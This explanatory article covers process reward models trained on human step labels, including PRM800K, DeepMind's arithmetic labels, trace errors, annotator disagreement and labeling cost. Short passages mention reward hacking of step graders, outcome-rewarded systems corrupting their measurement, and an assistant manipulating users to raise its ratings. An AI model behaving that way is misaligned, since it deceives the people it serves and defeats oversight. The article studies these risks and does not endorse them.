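# Human-labeled reasoning steps and the limits of graders trained on them

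## What a step grader is and why people train it on human labels

A step grader is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, while a simpler grader scores only the final answer. Researchers mostly use step graders on the output of language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, which solve more problems when they write out their working before they answer. A step grader first needs examples of good and bad steps to learn from, and the most direct way to get them is to pay people to read solutions and mark the steps. OpenAI collected about 800,000 such marks for a dataset called PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) describe in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

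### Graders and their uses

A *step* is the smallest unit a grader scores, either one part of a written solution, usually a line, or one action in a longer task. A *step label* is a judgment on one step, usually "correct" or "incorrect", and an *annotator* is a person who assigns these labels. A *step grader* (called a process reward model, or PRM, in papers) learns to predict step labels. An *outcome grader* (an outcome reward model, or ORM) learns only from whether the final answer was right.

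Outcome graders and step graders can both score every line of a solution, but they differ in the labels they are trained on. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. For the outcome grader, they labeled every line of a solution "correct" if the solution ended on the right number and "incorrect" if it did not. For the step grader, each line's label recorded whether the working was correct up to that point. A program can check a final number against the right answer, but the researchers had no program that could reliably check the middle of a solution, so the step labels had to come from people.

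In the basic design that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, set out, the grader takes in the problem and the first $t$ steps and returns a number $r_t$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that step $t$ is correct. Training adjusts the grader to make this quantity small, averaged over many steps:

$$-y_t \log r_t - (1 - y_t)\log(1 - r_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is 1 if the annotator marked the step correct and 0 if they marked it incorrect. The penalty is close to zero when $r_t$ agrees with the mark, and it grows without limit as the grader becomes confident of the opposite. The formula uses the annotator's mark, not whether the step is actually correct, so training pushes the grader to match the annotators even where they are wrong.

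To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities. If a four-step solution receives 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95, the product is about 0.28, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

The simplest use of such a score is *best-of-N*. A language model writes N solutions to the same problem, the grader scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Lightman and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics. Their step grader picked a solution with the right final answer more often than their outcome grader did at every N they tried, and the gap widened as N grew.

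*Reinforcement learning against a grader* changes the model. In one version that Uesato and colleagues ran, the model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the grader chose the highest-scoring one, and the model continued from there until it reached an answer or had written 15 steps. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions and repeated the cycle. After a few rounds, the model produces high-scoring steps unaided, but it can also learn the grader's mistakes. *VeriGate (2026)*, a paper on combining step scores with answer checks, warns that step graders are learned models and therefore open to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

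### A right answer from a wrong step

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a solution with faulty reasoning that would pass a check of its final answer. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. In the first step, the model correctly multiplies three outings by two masks to get six masks a day. In the next step, the model writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies six by two and gets 12, the correct answer.

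The answer, 12, is correct. The sentence that produced it makes no sense, although it contains the same multiplication a competent solver would have done. This solution has a *trace error*, which means that at least one step is wrong but the final answer is correct. (The written steps together are usually called a "trace".) If this solution went into the training data for an outcome grader, every line would be labeled "correct", including the one about two days in a day.

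One step in Tyrion's problem is sound and the other is lucky, and this difference affects what a grader can learn. A *sound step* is correct and justified by what the solver knew at the time. A *lucky step* is wrong or unjustified, but a good result follows it anyway. Soundness does not depend on the result, so a doctor who orders the right test has taken a sound step even if the test misses the disease. A solver who multiplies by two because "there are 2 days in a day" has taken a lucky step, because the reason is wrong but the total comes out right.

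Any adult can spot the trouble with Tyrion's masks, but other lucky steps take more care. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts a small model's unsound but successful solutions into six types. One type rests on numerical coincidence. For example, a solver simplifying 16/64 crosses out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. Another rests on an unproved assumption. The solver assumes a triangle is equilateral, and the triangle with the largest possible area happens to be equilateral. The most common type applies an operation without checking that it is allowed. The solver divides by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$, which causes no error because $x$ turns out to be 2. Whether that division counts as a wrong step depends on how strict the reader is.

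Some lucky steps probably come from memory. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. For problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right result without deriving it, the list included the correct answer 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the other unsound types. They suspect that the model had seen these answers in its training data, but concede that the evidence is correlational. If they are right, the written working did not produce those answers.

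How common trace errors are depends on the model, the problems and who judges the steps. The Tyrion solution, which Uesato and colleagues chose as an example of bad reasoning, came from a model they had rewarded only for right final answers. Of that model's correct answers, 19.8% contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%), so checking only final answers would barely have distinguished them. The trace-error figures are uncertain because they depend on whether one rater or both had to see the mistake. The first could be between 7.9% and 31.7%, and the second between 4.8% and 18.0%.

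Much stronger models still reach correct answers through false steps. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems written by experts. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. That count leaves out plausible claims that lack a justification, which Mang and colleagues would often have included, so a stricter reader would find more flawed solutions.

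In the same data, 24 of the 107 physics solutions with at least one false step (22%) still reached the right answer. The corresponding share is 49.5% in *GRACE (2026)*, a benchmark for reasoning from supplied documents, partly because a model can ignore the documents and rely on information learned in training, which is often true.

### Why grade the steps

The practical argument for step labels is that they locate the error. If a twenty-line solution ends on the wrong number, an outcome label shows only that something went wrong, and the learner has to work out where. Lightman and colleagues point out that this gets worse as problems get harder, because most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so one more "incorrect" label gives little information. *The Critical Horizon (2026)* formalizes the argument. With outcome labels alone, the learner has a full record of what happened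 at each step but not of whether the step was valid, so the only evidence about a step is whether solutions that contain it tend to end differently. Outcome labels therefore can't expose an invalid step that happens to leave the success rate unchanged, and someone has to read the step to catch it.

The case for human step labels is weaker than its advocates sometimes suggest when a task has a cheap, reliable answer key and nobody will read the working. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome grader agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. In effect, it had learned to check steps without anyone labeling them. They explain that recognising a good step is easier than working out the final answer, and that in school arithmetic a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. They doubt that the result would carry over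 to areas where bad conduct is rewarded, such as when an assistant raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

The other argument concerns what kind of reasoning gets rewarded. An outcome grader favors any reasoning that leads to a good result, while a step grader favors steps that people have approved, which OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) calls reasoning "endorsed by humans". Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, made an early, general statement of this view in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), and credited most of the ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. They imagine an AI adviser for business decisions. Developers could train it on returns, so that it picks actions that look good in hindsight, or on the judgment of a supervisor who evaluates each action before its results are known.

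Stuhlmüller and Byun expect it to be safer to reward a system based on whether a supervisor approved each step beforehand than to reward it for results. A system rewarded for results has an incentive to do anything that raises the measured result, and corrupting the measurement is sometimes the easiest way. When the reward depends on the supervisor's approval instead, the system gets no extra reward for corrupting the measurement.

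They were less sure that developers would choose it. They note that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results had already displaced the more structured ones.

### Who can judge a step

Both arguments need someone who can tell a sound step from one that worked by luck. *The Critical Horizon* assumes this in its definition of step supervision, where the learner receives the truth about each step. Real annotators give opinions, which get worse as the subject gets harder.

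Uesato and colleagues use computer chip design as an example. Instruments can measure a chip's power consumption and area, so anyone can reward a layout for keeping both low, but only someone who knows how to design chips can reward the individual design decisions. Stuhlmüller and Byun want to use step supervision for forecasts over decades, government policy and AI safety research, because results in those fields arrive too late or never. Experts in those fields also disagree about what a good step looks like, so competent judges are scarcest where the method would be most useful. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope to get around this by breaking long tasks into short ones that a person can understand, and they call doing so the fundamental problem to solve.

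Before their main physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently read the same 18 solutions. Any two of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the working contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step first went wrong. This was a small pilot, but a step grader depends most directly on the judgment they agreed on least. In the main study, the reviews by physicists and by AI models also often disagreed, and the lead author had to settle the label himself for 16 of the 24 solutions that had a correct answer but an error in the working.

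Annotators sometimes cannot reach a verdict. Mang and colleagues dropped four problems because they were beyond their annotators' abilities or the annotators were unsure how to read the solution. Dropping them was sensible, but the remaining labels cover only what the annotators could judge. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision (2026)* describes the central challenge for step graders as getting reliable labels without exhaustive human annotation. This emphasizes cost, which a larger budget helps with, but a larger budget does not help when no available annotator can assess a step.

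Human judgment can limit a step grader in two ways. The *training limit* is the accuracy beyond which more human labels of the same kind stop improving the grader. The *measurement limit* is the accuracy beyond which people can no longer use human labels to tell whether the grader is right.

Suppose that annotators mislabel one step in ten at random. Over many labels these mistakes partly cancel out, so the grader can become more accurate than the annotators and may still be far from the limit set by its training labels. But even a perfect grader would agree with their labels only 90% of the time, and nobody could tell from that score alone that the annotators caused the disagreements. If all the annotators instead overlook the same kind of error, more labels teach the grader to overlook it too. On a test marked by the same people, a grader that overlooks the error will score higher than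 one that catches it.

Developers can in principle avoid the training limit by getting labels from another source, such as software that checks formal proofs. But the measurement limit remains as long as graders are tested against human labels.

A similar problem has already appeared in the marking of final answers, which is much easier than marking steps. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, according to the benchmarks' own marking. Of the 152 apparent failures they reviewed on three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, they traced 148 to a defective question, a wrong reference solution or faulty automatic marking, and four to real mistakes by the model. One marking program had given zero to the answer $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key read $\sqrt{6}P/18$,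 which is the same quantity. The physicists could settle such cases because they could still solve the problems themselves.

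## How people labeled the steps in the first large datasets

DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023 each paid people to label the steps of machine-written solutions to math problems. Both teams chose problems with known answers and used those answers to pick solutions for labeling, to help the annotators and to score the finished graders. The models they studied are long out of date, but researchers still use OpenAI's dataset and the way both teams marked mistakes.

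### School arithmetic at DeepMind

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions. An annotator saw a problem, its worked solution (the *reference solution*) and a model's solution, and marked the model's first step that contained a major mistake, if there was one. The researchers then labeled the steps by rule, with every step before the mark "correct" and the marked step and all later ones "incorrect".

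In *first-error labeling*, an annotator marks the first incorrect step, and that one decision determines the label for every step. If the annotator marks step 4 of a seven-step solution, the first three steps are labeled "correct" and the last four "incorrect". Step 5 is labeled incorrect even if it correctly multiplies a wrong number, because each label records whether the working is correct up to that point.

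A major mistake was either a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The second criterion depends on where a step leads, and some lucky guesses would not count as major mistakes under either one. The solver who correctly guessed that a triangle was equilateral, for example, wrote nothing false and had nothing to undo. There are probably few chances to get lucky this way in school word problems, but there are more in competition problems.

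To get the most out of a small budget, the researchers used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and had annotators label three solutions to each. To qualify, annotators had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four trial solutions, and 21 of 91 candidates did. The researchers later threw out the labels of four annotators who disagreed too often with the others. That left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels.

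The reference solution helped annotators check the steps, but it may also have biased them towards one method. At first the researchers also asked annotators to rewrite the wrong step. They stopped partly because some rewrites stayed too close to the reference solution, even where the model had followed a different valid approach. They report this problem only for the rewrites, but the reference solution could also have led annotators to mark a correct but unfamiliar step as wrong.

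### What the arithmetic labels achieved

For the test, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem and the researchers picked one. Without a grader, they picked a solution with the most common answer. With a grader, they added up its scores for all the solutions that reached each answer, then picked the highest-scoring solution among those whose answer had the highest total. For each model, annotators then checked 200 of the picked solutions that had the right final answer for wrong steps. The table shows the main results from Uesato and colleagues.

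| How the model learned | How the researchers picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Trace errors among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reward for right final answers | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from the outcome grader | Outcome grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
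| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reward from the outcome grader | Outcome grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from the step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Each grader removed most of the trace errors from the model that imitated human solutions, reducing them from 11.4% to 3.5% with the step grader and 4.4% with the outcome grader. The difference between the two graders is about two solutions in 200, far smaller than the uncertainty. The step grader's figure ranges from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether one reader or both had to see the mistake. The experiment is good evidence for using a grader, but hardly any evidence that human step labels make a better one, at least in school arithmetic.

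One likely reason is that the outcome grader had learned to check steps, since it agreed with human step labels more often than with its own training labels. It also agreed more with the human labels on the last line of each solution, where the two kinds of label differ only if the answer is right but the working contains a mistake.

The two graders were also alike because the researchers built the step grader in the table from the outcome grader. They had too few labeled solutions to train it separately, so they adjusted the finished outcome grader with the human labels.

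The choice of reward made a larger difference. Of the two models that never imitated the human solutions, the one rewarded for correct final answers had a trace error rate of 12.4%, and the one rewarded by the outcome grader had a rate of 5.5%. The researchers used an outcome grader to pick solutions from both, so the reward probably explains most of the gap.

Human labels worked better than labels from a program that matched the numbers in intermediate calculations. With human labels, 14.1% of final answers were wrong, compared with 15.9% with the program's labels. The outcome grader, which used no step labels, had an error rate of 14.8%.

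The grader's score was also useful as a measure of confidence. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### How OpenAI built PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and about eighty times as many step labels. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of high-school competition mathematics, and a version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions with one step per line. Hunter Lightman said in a 2023 talk for OpenAI that the team ended up recruiting PhD students in mathematics and physics, who wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's for slightly more pay.

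Annotators labeled each step *positive*, *neutral* or *negative*. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, such as a line that restates the problem. It was positive if it also moved the solution forward, for example by factoring the equation. Every other step was negative. Elsewhere in the paper, Lightman and colleagues describe neutral as the label for ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones. This is hard to reconcile with the definition they gave annotators, under which a neutral step is harmless.

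Annotators labeled the steps in two phases. In the first, they rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen one rated positive. If all the candidates were bad, annotators could write their own. The process was slow. Many candidates repeated each other, and some solutions contained long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but brought the answer no closer. The first phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

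In OpenAI's second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and annotators stopped at the first step they labeled negative. DeepMind also used first-error labeling, but it filled in labels for the steps after the mistake by rule, whereas OpenAI left those steps out.

Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling each solution at the first mistake, partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. Both kinds of label mean that every step is fine if the solution is correct, and both show that a mistake exists if it is incorrect, so the step labels add only the mistake's position. Stopping there also keeps the human work similar, because without an answer key a person has to find a mistake to show that a solution is wrong. The disadvantage is that later steps go unlabeled, so a solution that makes a mistake on line 3 and corrects it on line 4 gets the same labels as one that never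 corrects it.

Before the second phase, every annotator labeled 30 screening questions for which the researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably count as incorrect. The researchers admitted people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They mixed another 10 to 20 such questions into each later round, removed annotators whose quality fell too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. These measures bring annotators closer to the researchers' judgment, but they would not correct the researchers' own mistakes.

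Annotators produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The researchers removed the quality-control questions and labels from tasks that an annotator could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels for training, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The unfinished tasks probably had a higher share of difficult steps, so the training set leans towards steps that people felt able to judge.

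### Choosing mistakes that look right

The second phase had ten rounds. In each one, the model wrote many solutions to each problem, the latest step grader scored them, and the researchers sent annotators the highest-scoring solutions that had a wrong final answer. They then retrained the grader on all the labels so far. Choosing examples that the current grader gets wrong is a form of *active learning*.

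Lightman and colleagues call a solution "convincing" if the grader scores it highly but its final answer is wrong. A high score means that the grader rates every step as probably correct, so a wrong answer shows that it missed a mistake, which an annotator can point to, unless the automatic answer check was mistaken.

They give an example of a wrong solution that got past even the finished grader. Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five colored balls. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution has the correct count of 30 possible sequences. Its next step sounds plausible but is wrong. It gives five ways to exchange the same color because there are five colors, which leads to an answer of 1/6. Bob has two balls of the color Alice moved and can return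 either one, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3.

This selection can only find mistakes that change the final answer. If the grader scores a lucky step highly and the final answer is right, the solution normally never reaches an annotator. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase reached the correct answer, and those were included either because the researchers added them on purpose or because the automatic check made an error. PRM800K therefore contains few trace errors for a grader to learn from, although catching them is one of the main reasons to label steps.

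Labelers still marked about 74% of the steps in the second phase as correct, because a wrong solution usually contains several good steps before its first mistake.

### Annotators who knew the answer

OpenAI's annotators could see the correct final answer to each problem while labeling steps. The researchers provided it because it can sometimes help annotators clear up their own misunderstandings, but they withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing annotators towards one way of solving the problem. The final answer therefore influenced both which solutions the researchers chose for PRM800K and how annotators judged the steps.

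Seeing the correct answer mostly helps annotators when a solution's answer is wrong. If they reach the last line without finding a mistake, they know they missed one and can go back. When the solution's answer is right, they have no such prompt, and the match may reassure them about a doubtful step in the middle. Annotators in DeepMind's data also agreed less about mistakes when the final answer was right. Lightman and colleagues report no trial with the answer hidden, so the size of either effect in PRM800K is unknown.

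The written instructions for the second phase gave some protection against judging steps in hindsight. A final answer had to be correct and follow clearly from the earlier reasoning. Annotators could also give the top label to a reasonable attempt that later failed, unless it was an obvious dead end. Under both rules, annotators were supposed to judge a step by what the solver knew at the time, as the definition of a sound step requires, but this is harder with the answer on the screen.

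An experiment with a language model as the annotator suggests how much such information can matter. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B label solutions in subjects from law to biology, giving it the correct answer and definitions based on PRM800K's. For a sample of 30 questions, the researchers agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions it had labeled fully correct and 70% of those in which it had found a mistake. When they removed both the definitions and the answer, agreement fell to 7% and 62%, respectively. Because they removed both at once, the test cannot show how much of the drop came from the missing answer. People with degrees in mathematics would also presumably depend less on the answer than this model did.

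### Correct steps that are hard to check

Under OpenAI's definition, an acceptable step contains only computations that "can be verified easily", so a correct step can still receive a negative label.

The full instructions, which Lightman and colleagues released with the data, define "easily." Checking a step should take no more than about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if the annotator is rusty in the topic. Annotators could use a calculator for simple sums or look up a theorem with a quick search. If they needed pencil and paper, or if the theorem was too obscure to find with a quick search, they had to mark the step as bad.

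There is a good case for penalizing an unexplained leap even when its result is true. A reader who cannot follow a solution has little reason to trust it, and the leap may be a guess or a result that the model has memorized. The rule therefore catches some lucky steps that checking only for truth would miss.

The negative label covers both false steps and true steps that take too long to check, so the grader has no way to tell them apart. This does limited harm on competition problems, because the solver can usually split a long computation into lines that each take a few seconds to verify. In advanced mathematics, an expert can need much longer than 30 seconds to check a single valid inference, which would count as a mistake under the same rule.

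Even in easy algebra, annotators need a convention about where a mistake begins. In one example from the instructions, a solver has to find every solution of $x^2 + x = 0$. The solver rewrites the equation as $x(x+1) = 0$, notes that if $x$ is not 0, dividing by $x$ gives $x + 1 = 0$, and answers $x = -1$, missing the solution $x = 0$. The instructions place the mistake in the last line, where the solver gives an incomplete answer, and allow either of the two favorable labels for the division. Another reader might place it at the division, where the solver set aside the case $x = 0$ and never returned to it. Annotators have to decide for themselves in cases the instructions don't discuss.

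### From step scores to a solution score

OpenAI's grader reads a solution and, after each step, estimates the probability of each of the three labels. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral as positive, so a step's score is the combined probability of those two labels. To rank whole solutions, they tried both the lowest step score and the product of all the step scores.

The product and the minimum of the step scores are close for short solutions but can differ widely for long ones. If three steps score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.60, the product is 0.58 and the minimum is 0.60. If forty steps each score 0.98, the product is only 0.45 but the minimum is 0.98. The product therefore ranks the three-step solution higher despite its one doubtful step, while the minimum ranks the forty-step solution higher.

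First-error labeling gives a reason to prefer the product. Because the labels stop at the first mistake, the grader only learns about steps whose predecessors are all correct. Its score for step $t$ therefore estimates the chance that this step is correct if everything before it is. The chance that all $n$ steps are correct is exactly the product of those chances:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(\text{step } t \text{ correct} \mid \text{steps } 1, \dots, t-1 \text{ correct})$$

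This holds even if mistakes tend to occur together. But it depends on accurate scores, because small errors multiply. If the true chance for each of the forty steps is 0.99 instead of 0.98, the solution has a 67% chance of being fully correct, compared with the 45% calculated from the grader's scores. Lightman and colleagues note that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

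DeepMind's labels record whether all the steps so far are correct, so the score after the last step already estimates whether the whole solution is correct. Multiplying the scores would count doubt about an early step several times.

The choice hardly mattered on MATH. With neutral steps counted as positive, the product led to a correct answer on 78.2% of the test problems and the minimum on 77.6%. With neutral steps counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The largest difference among these results is four problems out of 500. Some later researchers use only the score of the last step. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych did this in *SPARE*, a method for labeling steps automatically, because recent work had found that it gave better results.

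### The comparison on MATH

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved 4,500 problems from MATH's official test set into the training data and tested on the remaining 500. The model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The solution with the highest step-grader score had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome grader and 69.6% for majority voting, which takes the most common answer. The step grader also beat both baselines on newly released exams.

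The outcome grader trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger than PRM800K, while the step grader trained mostly on convincing wrong solutions. The researchers gave each method the best training set they could, so the graders differed in both the solutions and the labels they trained on, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labels.

All three figures also count only final answers. A selected solution that reaches the right answer through a lucky step counts as a success, as it would under outcome supervision. DeepMind had readers look for trace errors in the chosen solutions, but OpenAI's headline result includes no such check, so it shows that people's step labels helped a grader find right answers but not how often the reasoning behind those answers was sound.

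Lightman and colleagues needed to repeat the labeling under different conditions to separate the effects, but human labeling would have cost too much. They instead used their large grader to label the steps and trained much smaller graders on those labels. A step counted as incorrect if the large grader gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative.

They then trained three small graders on the same solutions. One received step labels from the large grader, up to the first mistake. Another received a single label for each solution, which was "correct" only if the large grader accepted every step. The last received a single label based on the final answer. The grader with step labels did best at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

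Of the two graders trained with a single label per solution, the one whose labels came from the large grader did better. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to trace errors, which the large grader can catch but an answer check misses. Part of the advantage of step labels therefore comes from removing trace errors from the training data, and the rest comes from showing where each mistake is. In his talk for OpenAI, Lightman suggested that much more outcome data might close the remaining gap.

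The same experiments may explain why DeepMind saw so little difference between its graders. Lightman and colleagues point out that, in their results, a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels perform similarly, and DeepMind had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

### How much the selection saved

Lightman and colleagues also used the large grader to test whether convincing mistakes are better training material than random solutions. A small grader, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers filled 80% of the training set with the highest-scoring wrong-answer solutions and the other 20% with the highest-scoring remaining solutions, whatever their answers. They estimated that random selection would need about 2.6 times as many labels for the same performance. In his talk, Lightman described the improvement as "a little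 bit better, but not a lot better".

No human annotator took part in that measurement. Labeling a convincing solution takes the large grader no more work than labeling any other. But a person may need more time to find a subtle mistake, and may miss it more often. If so, the saving in annotators' hours would be smaller than 2.6-fold, and the labels would contain more errors. The large grader could also miss some convincing mistakes, as it missed the one about the colored balls.

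The benefit of working in rounds is even more doubtful, though PRM800K relied on retraining between its ten rounds. When the researchers retrained the small grader that selected solutions between rounds, the process became unstable, and they could not identify why. The resulting graders were no better. They still expect some version of retraining to help, but say they have no concrete evidence for it.

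### PRM800K in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train graders on PRM800K. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues trained two on it to compare with graders trained on automatic labels. They estimated that PRM800K's labels were about 80% accurate, only slightly better than their own AI labels at about 75%.

Rizvi and colleagues describe two recent graders, ThinkPRM and R-PRM, trained on written checks of solutions. A stronger model wrote the checks, and the developers kept only those whose verdicts on the steps matched the human labels in PRM800K. If an annotator marked a correct step as negative because it took too long to verify, this filter would discard a check that correctly accepted the step.

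Rizvi and colleagues object that this approach needs existing step labels, which many subjects lack. In their own method, a language model compares each step with a reference solution, much as DeepMind's annotators did in 2022. They test it partly on the 500 problems that OpenAI held back, now a standard test called MATH-500.

The labeling rules have also spread beyond mathematics. Zeng and colleagues use them for law, history and philosophy, keeping a solution's steps up to the first mistake and discarding the rest. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a manual page for the annotation tool Potato, describes a mode based on PRM800K for labeling the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. By default, the annotator clicks the first incorrect action and the software marks every earlier action as correct.

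## What step labels cost and how often annotators disagree

Checking a solution can take an annotator ten minutes or four hours, depending on the problem and how thorough the check has to be. Annotators also disagree more about harder problems. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of labeled solutions that researchers use to test graders.

### Hours and pay

Proofs are especially slow to label. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 52 annotators label 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof. Thirty-five of the annotators had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, and annotators could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. The 1,860 steps still took more than 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes each. On average, an annotator spent 90 minutes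 grading a solution and reviewers spent another 63. The slowest took up to four hours.

The annotators probably spent much of that time on checks that the instructions required. If a step cited a theorem, they had to confirm that its conditions held and that the solver had applied it correctly. If the solver claimed that a second case followed "by a similar argument", they had to confirm that the argument carried over. OpenAI limited PRM800K annotators to about 30 seconds per step, which spared them this work.

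At the pace of annotation in *Hard2Verify*, the 800,000 labels in PRM800K would have taken about 215,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person. This explains the appeal of methods that need less human labor, such as labeling a step automatically by how often continuations from it reach the right answer.

Annotators' pay is harder to find than their hours. Pandit and colleagues do not publish what their annotators earned, and Uesato and colleagues state only that DeepMind requires at least a living wage for the worker's location. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report paying each annotator $2 a solution, or $12 an hour, because a solution took about ten minutes in a pilot. Their benchmark has 3,595 solutions to science and logic questions. The annotators, who had bachelor's degrees, had to find the first wrong step, name the type of error and explain it.

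Three people labeled each solution, for a total of $6 per solution, or about 44 cents per step at an average of 13.7 steps. The full cost was higher because this figure excludes quality inspections, the time annotators spent resolving disagreements, and solutions that the researchers paid for and then discarded.

At $12 an hour, the labels in *Hard2Verify* would have cost about $30 a solution. People with graduate degrees in mathematics usually earn more than that. At an illustrative $50 an hour, the labels would cost $125 a solution and about $13 a step, roughly thirty times the cost per step in *LSR-Ben*. The higher wage accounts for only part of the difference, and the rest comes from the extra time spent labeling each step.

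### How agreement falls on harder problems

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest figures on disagreement. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had all passed an exam and completed a tutorial, marked the first wrong step in each solution or reported that there was none.

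Three annotators read each solution. If their verdicts differed, the researchers added a fourth annotator and, if needed, a fifth, stopping as soon as three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. The table shows how many annotators it took to reach agreement on the solutions they kept.

| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error: first three agreed | Solutions with an error: needed a fourth annotator | Solutions with an error: needed a fifth annotator | Correct solutions: first three agreed |
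|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

Annotators agree much less often on flawed solutions than on correct ones, partly because of how the researchers counted agreement. There is only one way to label a solution correct, but an annotator can place the first error at any step, so two people who both reject a solution are counted as disagreeing even if they mark neighboring steps. In the small physics pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed twice as often on whether the working contained an error as on where the error began.

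Annotators agree less often on olympiad problems than on school arithmetic, and the greater length of olympiad solutions does not easily explain the decline. Longer solutions give annotators more steps to choose from when locating an error, but agreement also falls on correct solutions, which have no error to locate.

Disagreement adds to the cost because each extra reading takes another expert's time. If each discarded solution was read five times, Zheng and colleagues used between five and six readings per published solution.

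Comparable figures are missing for difficult proofs. Pandit and colleagues put each solution through three rounds of review to resolve disagreements, but do not report how often the annotators disagreed beforehand.

### What happens to contested solutions

Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions their annotators read, nearly all because no three annotators agreed. The table omits these solutions, so it makes the annotators look more certain than they were.

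The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the solutions that the researchers kept. Three matching verdicts were enough to keep a solution, so hardly any of the discarded solutions can have had such agreement. By a rough calculation, including the discarded solutions lowers the agreement rate to about 46%.

Discarding contested solutions also limits what a test can show about a grader. If a grader matches the published labels on 90% of the kept solutions, which make up 70% of those the annotators read, it is known to match the experts on 63% of the original set. The discarded 30% have no agreed labels to compare its verdicts with. These solutions are probably the hardest to judge, and people using the grader will encounter similar ones.

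The estimated rate of trace errors is uncertain for the same reason. Among kept solutions with a correct final answer, the share that contained a wrong step rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The researchers do not break down the discarded solutions by group. If they discarded 30% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers, the true share could be from 36%, if all the discarded ones were sound, to 66%, if they were all flawed. The rise with difficulty probably holds anyway because it is so large, but the figure for any one collection is much less exact than it appears.

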